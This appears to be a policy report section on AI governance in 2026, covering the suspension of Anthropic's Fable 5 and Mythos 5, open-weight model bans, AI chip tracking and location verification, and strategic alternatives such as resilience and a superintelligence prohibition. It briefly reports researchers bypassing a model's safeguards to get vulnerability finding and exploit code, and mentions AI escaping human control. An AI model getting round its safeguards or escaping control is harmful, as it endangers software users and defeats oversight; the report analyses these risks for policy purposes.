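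### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set out a framework for government review of advanced models, but the United States still had no compulsory testing regime. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, thought the framework had the makings of a workable system but criticised Trump for leaving it voluntary.

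On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

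The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow bypass and objected that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set out a transparent process for doing so.

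Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the incident, but if its tests were right, the withdrawal removed almost none of the capability that had prompted it.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It also says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them.

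On June 26, the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. Tech Policy Press, which described export controls as a blunt tool, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

The episode shows that a government can cut off a dangerous model within hours if the weights stay on computers that a cooperative company controls. It also shows that restricting access by nationality is a poor way to keep models from rogue actors. As written, the order would have let an American terrorist keep using Fable while barring a British hospital's security team. In practice, it took Mythos away from defenders who were using it to find flaws. Anthropic's customer checks were not good enough to allow a narrower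 response.

Lutnick said afterwards that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A licensing system also requires approval before release, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. The administration had still not published its framework in October, so companies could not easily prepare for its tests. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

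### Open-weight models

None of this would have worked if Anthropic had published Fable's weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and that users can get around its safeguards, for example by training it further. Customer checks don't help either, because people can run the model on their own computers without going through a company that could check them.

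*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. The precedent for this ban is the Biological Weapons Convention, under which countries gave up a whole class of weapons. The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in breach of it. A breach of the proposed ban would at least be obvious, because the weights would be public, but it would be too late to undo.

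The ban would leave most open models alone, which makes it much easier to defend than a general prohibition, but the threshold is hard to set. If it were the score that o3 achieved in early 2025, some open models may well have crossed it already. In an older estimate, from *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found that the best open models performed about 15% worse than closed ones. The best open models now come from China and are some months behind the leading American models. The laboratory trial suggests that a test score is the wrong threshold, since models that beat experts on tests gave novices only modest help in practice. A threshold based on that practical help would be better, but Hong and colleagues took eight weeks to measure it, and developers now release new models every few months.

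A short lag also limits what any control on American companies can achieve. If open models reach the same level within a year, withholding a dangerous capability gives defenders less than a year to prepare. That could be enough time to repair software, but it is not much time to stockpile vaccines and protective equipment.

Supporters of open models cite security as well as innovation. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. This argument is persuasive for software, because a small company or hospital can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own systems. It is less persuasive for biology, because finding a weakness in the human immune system does not provide a way to repair it.

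Another argument is that if only a few companies and governments can run the best models, everyone else depends on their permission. Katzke and Futerman's worry about concentrated power at home applies here too. Users around the world experienced some of this dependence when Fable was withdrawn. An article in Just Security adds that most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to develop frontier models and will build on open ones. If the United States stopped producing open models, these users would turn to Chinese ones, and China's progress probably wouldn't slow.

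These objections are strong against a broad ban but weaker against one limited to virology, because a start-up or a ministry rarely needs a model with expert knowledge of dangerous viruses, and legitimate virologists could use a closed one through verified accounts. A ban without China would achieve little, though, since China publishes the best open models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want an agreement among governments and appeal to China's own fear of terrorism.

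In 2026, the American debate was mostly about China rather than terrorists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions over Chinese open models were "on the table", according to an article in Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations replied with a letter opposing broad restrictions. An article on Tech Policy Press agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argued that open models should still have to meet the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones. Developers could meet some of these by testing models before publication or leaving dangerous virology out of the training data, but they could not promise to monitor users after publication.

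American law may also limit efforts to keep weaponisable AI from rogue actors. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that the Court has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do.

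Export law has mostly not restricted open models so far. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 covered chip sales and the storage of advanced model weights abroad (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but it exempted published weights. The analyst Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Trump administration was not enforcing its controls on models when it acted against Anthropic. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The most obvious chokepoint is hardware, since even a freely downloaded frontier model needs many AI chips to run at scale.

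## Tracking AI chips

A government that wants to know who could train a frontier model or run one at scale can start by finding out who has the chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "compute security" and proposes that states treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Officials would know where each chip was, and smugglers would struggle to move one unnoticed.

### Why chips are the point of control

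Unlike research insights and model weights, which can leak without any physical object being moved, AI chips have to be transported. Because very few companies design and make the leading chips, officials could start their records with those companies instead of tracing chips back from thousands of buyers.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that controlling chips would substantially limit what rogue actors can do, because a model's abilities depend heavily on the computing power used to train it. They cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between that computing power and a model's scores on standard benchmarks.

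That conclusion is much stronger for training a model than for running one. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could therefore repeat the training in about 58 days, while a single server with eight of them would need nearly 200 years. But one such server can run many of the open-weight models that others have trained. A terrorist may therefore need only a few chips to have a working model, whereas a bomb takes more than a little uranium.

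### Licences, records and inspections

The proposed system would track each chip from its sale until it is scrapped. If Nvidia wanted to sell 1,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia, it would first apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. The application would identify the chips, the buyer and any transfers the buyer planned. Companies with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or relocation to the authorities. These reports would form a register of where the chips were and who had them.

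Officers would then visit data centres and compare the chips on site with the register. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 50 of the 1,000 chips were missing, an officer looking for 50 randomly chosen serial numbers from the register would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use, could confirm that the chips were still there. Satellite images could help officials find large undeclared data centres.

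When an owner reported that chips had failed or become obsolete, someone would have to verify their disposal so that they did not reappear on the black market. Anyone caught with unauthorised chips would face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future purchases.

Most of this is ordinary customs work, which makes it easy to start but dependent on staff. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the bureau's resources are extremely constrained and that a crackdown on smuggling is almost impossible, because tracing the chips involves many companies and countries. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that a company can move incriminating objects before auditors arrive if their visits are predictable. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the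 same reason.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification would let officials check chips far more often than they could visit them. The usual proposal relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works like this:

1. A server at a known and secure site, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
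3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and records how long the exchange took.
4. The landmark halves that time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Take a chip with a licence for Kuala Lumpur and a landmark in Singapore, about 300 km away. Along a perfectly straight cable the round trip would take 3 milliseconds, but real cables wind about and network equipment adds delay, so suppose that it takes 8. The greatest possible distance is then:

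(8 ÷ 2) × 200 = 800 km

Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take nearly 20 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China.

A congested network might have stretched the reply to 25 milliseconds, which would allow a distance of 2,500 km, too far to rule out China. The landmark would repeat the test and keep the shortest time. Extra delay can only make a chip seem farther away, so network trouble can cause false alarms but not false reassurance. A cautious operator would also allow for radio or laser links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond. That would raise the limit in the example to 1,200 km, still well short of China.

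More landmarks narrow the area. If a server in Bangkok gets its reply in 14 milliseconds, the chip is also within 1,400 km of Bangkok, which rules out Borneo and southern Sumatra. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, enough to identify the country in most cases. It is harder to identify the country when a chip is near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a 2-millisecond reply to a landmark there would leave a strip of Chinese territory within range, and an inspector might have to check which country the chip is in.

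The hardware seems close to ready. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, that much of the necessary technology is already built into Nvidia's chips. Two sources said that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the legislation, reports working prototypes on H100s. Alphabet's tracking shows that the method can work at scale, but because the chips are in its own data centres, it doesn't show how well the method works when a chip's owner wants to deceive the tracker.

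### Attestation, expiring licences and network limits

Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could defeat the location check by having a computer near the landmark answer on behalf of a chip in another country. Remote attestation is meant to reveal such tampering. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of the software that controls it, signs the fingerprint and sends it to a trusted authority, which compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version. (A company's attestation, by contrast, is only a signed statement that its chips are all accounted for.) *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests adapting the H100's existing security features for this purpose through firmware, the basic software that runs a chip, without redesigning the hardware.

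The paper goes further and proposes that each chip stop working unless it regularly receives a new cryptographic signature from its supplier, much as an owner can remotely disable a stolen iPhone. If each signature lasted 30 days, a smuggled chip would be useless within a month. A related idea, geofencing, would make a chip shut down or run more slowly if it detected that it had crossed a forbidden border.

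These measures would discourage smuggling far more than a location check, which can only raise an alarm. But they would also give the office that issues the signatures the power to switch off chips worldwide. A software fault or a hacker there could shut down chips in hospitals and banks, and foreign customers would have to trust Washington never to use the power in a trade dispute.

The last group of measures would limit what chips can do together. A chip could connect only to others on an approved list, or could run existing models but need special authorisation to train new ones. Based on the figures for GPT-4, someone with thousands of smuggled chips who could link only eight at a time would have great trouble training a frontier model, although each group of eight could still run one. Slow connections between the groups might partly get around the limit, and engineers have good commercial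 reasons to make better use of them.

### The evidence on smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The low end would be a minor problem, but the median would fill one of the largest data centres in the world. A range this wide shows how little the government knows about where chips go after sale, which is an argument for a register.

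Court cases give firmer numbers but cover far fewer chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Agents seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash, and a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty. At around $30,000 a chip, $160 million buys a little over 5,000 chips, or about 4% of the median estimate for 2024. Either most smuggling goes undetected or the estimate is too high, and court records aren't enough to determine which.

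The most important case at the end of 2026 concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. On December 8, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* identifies the executive as Shuwei Shao. Prosecutors are also examining Megaspeed itself, which has denied wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations, but they closely resemble the example in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published 21 months earlier, in which a facility in Singapore buys chips under a valid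 licence and reroutes them to China.

Nvidia's account of chip smuggling has changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips inside. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two statements and argues that the company's business never required it to know where its chips ended up. Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because he had strong reason to deny it, but it doesn't show how many chips are smuggled.

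### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers followed with a House version on May 15, as described in Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

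The sponsors of the *Chip Security Act* presented tracking partly as a way to sell more chips. The act's original text (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025) suggests that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Accepting tracking in exchange is reasonable for a country such as Malaysia, which might otherwise face tighter limits because some of its importers smuggle chips.

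The fullest version of the proposal is from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the Michigan Republican offered in June for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the secretary of commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that leaves the United States or moves within or between foreign countries. The secretary could choose among several kinds:

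- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US company that keeps continuous control of them or from another organisation that the secretary considers reliable
- location checks using signals from a landmark server
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

So the law would not necessarily put a location check on any chip. That flexibility has advantages, since an American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Frankfurt could certify its inventory, and a secure site with no internet connection could accept auditors instead. But it would also let a secretary who did not want to burden Nvidia rely mostly on paperwork.

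Huizenga's text would also not direct the secretary to require kill switches, geofencing or changes to hardware. The secretary could keep a register of each exported chip's location and user, but would not have to. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill left out consumer hardware and put off more invasive measures until after further study.

Lawmakers have weakened the bill as they revised it. Rehman shows that the first version gave the secretary 180 days to impose the basic requirement, and the committee's version gave a year, which Huizenga's June text kept. The committee's version called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text calls for it only so far as it matches the secretary's own recommendations. The committee's version also required companies to report chips that failed a check, but under the June text the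 final rule only "may include" this requirement. If the June text became law this month, basic checks would be due in December 2027, and stronger ones might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, after several generations of chips had gone on sale.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require ten more employees and cost the government $12 million through 2031. The cost is low partly because companies would do most of the tracking. Ten people could write rules and process licences, but not also inspect the world's data centres.

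### The defence bill and sales to China

A senior House Republican released the final text of the defence bill on December 8, and the House could vote on it within days. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe three chip measures. One requires businesses to track their chips. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told them that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

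None of this was law on December 9. The prospects look good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century and The Business Times reported that it was on track to do so again. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had also given the approval that the chip measures needed. But a year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the same annual bill. The prospects are better this time in large part because lawmakers learned that Huang had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang denies having shared sensitive information. Lawmakers' outrage may be enough to pass the measures, but it may not last through the years of rule-writing that follow.

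The Commerce Department has loosened some of its export controls. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. That December, on the same day that prosecutors announced the $160 million smuggling case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. The department then replaced its presumption against such sales with a review of each application. The Chinese government was cautious at first, but by late January 2026 it had let three of the country's largest technology companies buy H200s, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner.

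*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still allows H200 sales to China case by case. The defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell chips, which are one generation ahead, and so protect that lead without ending legal sales. As of December 2026, the US withholds Blackwell chips from China and prosecutes people who move either kind of chip without a licence.

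### Objections from Nvidia and China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives seem to have been more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, Foster, a sponsor of the bill, recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

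In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling. Because customers choose whether to run it, it would not stop a customer who is a smuggler. The software is therefore better evidence that tracking is feasible than that Nvidia is already doing it.

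The trade associations have a better argument for testing at global scale before any legal requirement. If a method wrongly flagged one chip in a thousand, every million chips would produce 1,000 false alarms, more than BIS would have the staff to investigate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that nobody can test at global scale without first deploying at global scale. Starting in a few high-risk countries would address both concerns, and Huizenga's text would allow this by letting the secretary set different requirements for different regions.

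Nvidia's objection in principle concerns back doors, hidden ways around a system's security. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its products had back doors and insisted that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", the Taipei Times (2025) reported. A few days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, confirmed that officials were discussing changes to chips that would make them easier to locate.

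Supporters of tracking can reply that a location check need not be secret. Nvidia could publish the code, and a chip that responds to a timing signal reveals roughly where it is and nothing about what it is computing. This is a good defence of the Chip Security Act, but supporters also want more than location checks. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes chips that disable themselves, and Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with the licence verified before the chip could connect. These proposals give Chinese officials good reason to suspect that American chips might one day have an off switch, even without any evidence that today's chips contain one.

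Beijing also objects to the controls themselves. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's reaction in July, when lawmakers moved to put the three measures into the defence bill. China has an obvious interest in objecting, but American pressure does give it a reason to replace Nvidia's chips with its own.

### What tracking would miss

The largest gap in chip tracking is rented computing. A Chinese company can pay to use chips that stay in Malaysia and would pass every location check, so the defence bill's licence for remote access may matter as much as the tracking. The licence would also be harder to enforce, because no chips go missing when a customer rents through a shell company.

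China also makes its own AI chips, and no American register would include them. They are less capable than Nvidia's best, but every improvement in them makes export controls less effective. Better software has a similar effect, because as developers get the same performance from less computing power, a stock of chips once too small to worry about becomes enough for a dangerous model.

Tampering is the most uncertain of the gaps. A well-funded state with physical possession of a chip would probably defeat some of its protections eventually. It is less clear whether it could do so cheaply for 100,000 chips, and Huizenga's text sensibly calls for the secretary to estimate the cost of tampering at scale. A protection that took a specialist a week per chip to defeat would still stop most smuggling.

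### Three different aims

Advocates of tracking AI chips often conflate three aims: keeping chips from rogue actors, slowing China, and verifying an agreement between governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* does this too. Its chapter on nonproliferation is about terrorists, but in its example of smuggling, the chips end up in China. Tracking measures serve some of these aims much better than others.

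| Measure | Stopping rogue actors | Slowing China | Verifying an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Block large purchases, but not small ones | Main purpose | Little use |
| Chip register | Helps trace missing chips | Helps expose smugglers | Essential, if it covers every party's chips |
| Location checks | Little use in permitted countries | Main purpose | Useful, if every party accepts them |
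| Attestation and expiring licences | Make stolen chips useless | Make smuggled chips useless | Can confirm that nobody has altered a chip |
| Network limits | Prevent large training runs, but not use of existing models | Limit smuggled chips | Could enforce a cap on training |
| Licences for remote access | Could identify dangerous renters | Close a major gap | Little use |
| Ban on Blackwell sales | Almost none | Main purpose | None |

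The Chip Security Act is mostly about China. Huizenga's text defines a "destination of concern" as a country under a US arms embargo, or any other country that the secretary adds. A cult that bought a server in Japan would not be flagged, because Japan is a permitted destination. To catch such a group, officials would need to know who the buyer was and what the chips were for. Checks by sellers or cloud companies are better suited to finding that out than chip tracking is.

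Verifying a treaty would also require more than the Act provides. Rehman argues that the register should be compulsory because its records could later help governments check compliance with a treaty. But Huizenga's text exempts all chips inside the United States. China would most want to count those chips, since an American national project would use them. A register for a treaty would have to include them and China's domestic chips, and each side would have to let the other check the entries.

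The aims can also conflict. If China's leaders see tracking as a way to hold their country back, they have less reason to accept it as a neutral way to check an agreement. If export bans push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, less of the world's computing power will be on any American register, and terrorists might also get access to the unregistered chips. A government that cared mainly about terrorists might sell China more chips on condition that they could be tracked, while one that cared mainly about staying ahead would sell fewer, with or without tracking.

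## Mutual restraint and resilience as alternatives

Some analysts reject both a crash programme and a standoff based on sabotage. Several at RAND want the United States to be able to withstand a rival's AI, so that neither country needs to attack the other to feel safe. Others want governments to agree not to build superintelligence, at least until researchers know how to control it. The two groups differ mainly over how much the first country to build superintelligence would gain.

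### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and reach some fields long before others. Even a brilliant discovery takes time to test, and factories take time to turn it into weapons. He therefore expects no country to gain a decisive advantage suddenly, so no rival would face a single moment when it had to attack or accept defeat. He worries more about a series of separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or a model causing damage on its own.

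His plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

1. **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would make this official doctrine, work with Beijing against shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, and hold back in using new AI capabilities so as not to appear bent on domination.
2. **Intelligence.** American agencies would learn as much as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere. They would also watch for misuse and loss of control, and improve their ability to trace attacks.
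3. **Investment.** The United States would keep developing and using AI so that it did not fall far behind.
4. **Resilience.** The government would disperse, conceal and harden parts of the country's AI infrastructure. It would also strengthen cybersecurity, protect power and water supplies, and prepare essential services to keep running at reduced capacity.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM depends on a standing threat to attack first.

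Parts of Mazarr's plan are hard to reconcile. He wants Washington to be open about its intentions while hiding some of its data centres, and China might focus more on what was hidden. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also warn that hardening could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr can reply that hardening is much less alarming if no such bid could succeed quickly, but this would reassure China only if it shared his forecast.

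The plan may work for now. Mazarr notes that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. The plan would fail if a sudden threshold appeared, most likely through an intelligence recursion, or if either government came to believe one was close.

Resilience also has limits against smaller groups. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, will be far cheaper to carry out than to defend against. Even where defenders could eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers may get the tools they need before defenders have fixed the weaknesses those tools exploit.

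### AGI Rideout

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Bombers parked together on an airfield tempt an enemy to strike first, because one surprise attack could destroy them all. Putting missiles on submarines removes that temptation, because the enemy can't find them all and would face retaliation.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think an all-out race is dangerous partly because each side expects the winner's advantage to be overwhelming and lasting. Under their strategy, the United States would prepare to avoid disaster however the race goes, including if China reaches AGI first, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

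They want to make the American AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. Work on the ecosystem could start with the weaknesses that Jeremie and Edouard Harris found in data centres and their supply chains. Spare parts, second suppliers and the ability to move work to another site would help.

Spreading the work over several sites makes it harder for an attacker to stop. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of disabling any one site. With ten sites, any of which could carry on alone, the chance of disabling all of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The real benefit would be smaller, since one software flaw or power failure could affect several sites and the largest training runs need many chips working together.

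Military countermeasures would above all have to protect the nuclear deterrent, including submarines, warning systems and the links that carry orders. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks both expect superintelligence to threaten it. If enough of the deterrent survived, a country with much better AI would still risk its own cities by attacking.

These preparations would weaken both countries' incentive to strike first. China would gain less from an attack if the United States could recover, and the United States would have less reason to attack China if it were confident it could survive a Chinese lead. But the same protection would make it safer for the United States to seek dominance. Submarines helped keep the Cold War stable partly because both superpowers had them, so AGI Rideout would probably work best if China were resilient too.

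The strategy can work only if the first mover's advantage is limited or grows slowly enough for others to respond. If AI compressed decades of weapons research into a year or two, new defences could be obsolete before they were finished. Spare electrical transformers would also be little help against a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also written for RAND, makes a more optimistic case. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become normal. The benefit that matters is then what a country keeps after subtracting the damage. For example, suppose the winner of the race to advanced AI gains 10 a year but loses 4 to accidents and misuse, while a country that arrives two years later also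 gains 10 but loses only 2. The latecomer catches up in total net benefit eight years after the winner's arrival and then pulls ahead.

Jackson's argument gives a government that wants to win a reason to spend money on safety. It assumes that the benefits accumulate over years and that the winner does not use its early lead to stop others from catching up. A country's own precautions would also protect it less if incidents spread across borders.

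### Keeping options open

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* (2026) recommends a strategy called Freedom of Action, in which the United States spends money now to keep several options available, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 473* (2026). The paper does not depend on one view of the first mover's advantage.

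The spending would go to four areas. The first is what RAND calls a human-AI ecosystem, which includes safety research, tools that preserve human control, and help for people whose lives AI disrupts. The second is a security architecture, with better information about frontier models and chips, technology for verifying agreements, and regulators who understand AI. The third is an overhaul of the government's national security agencies, and the fourth is education and emergency plans to help citizens and firms respond to AI. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that rivals need a stable security architecture before anyone can build a human-AI ecosystem.

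The money would keep seven possible strategies within reach:

| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' programmes |
| Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence with a consortium that includes China |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, testing, phased releases and the ability to recover from incidents |
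| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
| Continuity of Society | Build self-sustaining settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid development to produce safety |

The best choice depends on five uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether governments can cooperate on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive advantage, and whether a government can suppress other AI programmes. Dominance makes sense only if a decisive advantage is possible and the United States could keep it. If a government cannot suppress other programmes, Deterrence fails, and a moratorium could not stop a country that refused to join.

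Some purchases are useful in several of these futures. Verification technology, for instance, would support both Co-Development and a moratorium. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) also looked for "no-regret steps" after comparing six possible strategies.

Some options undermine others. If Washington prepared for dominance, Beijing would be less likely to join a consortium or a moratorium. A halt also becomes harder to enforce as chips and research spread. Freedom of Action would fail if the United States waited so long for certainty that only one option was left. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration, so Washington may already be making that choice.

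### The call for a prohibition

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, among the signatories. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. The statement gathered more than 50,000 signatures, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

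The institute also published a poll in which 5% supported the current lack of regulation and 73% wanted robust regulation (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." The poll doesn't quite show that, because some people who want regulation may still want their country to win the race.

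According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Scher and colleagues largely agree about a pause by the United States alone. In 2025 they thought the nearest Chinese company might catch up after about six months. They want the United States and China to stop together and then bring in everyone else.

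### What a treaty would forbid

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft treaty, based partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have since written a much more detailed one. MIRI, a nonprofit, expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, so Scher and colleagues think the first country to build it would probably gain nothing.

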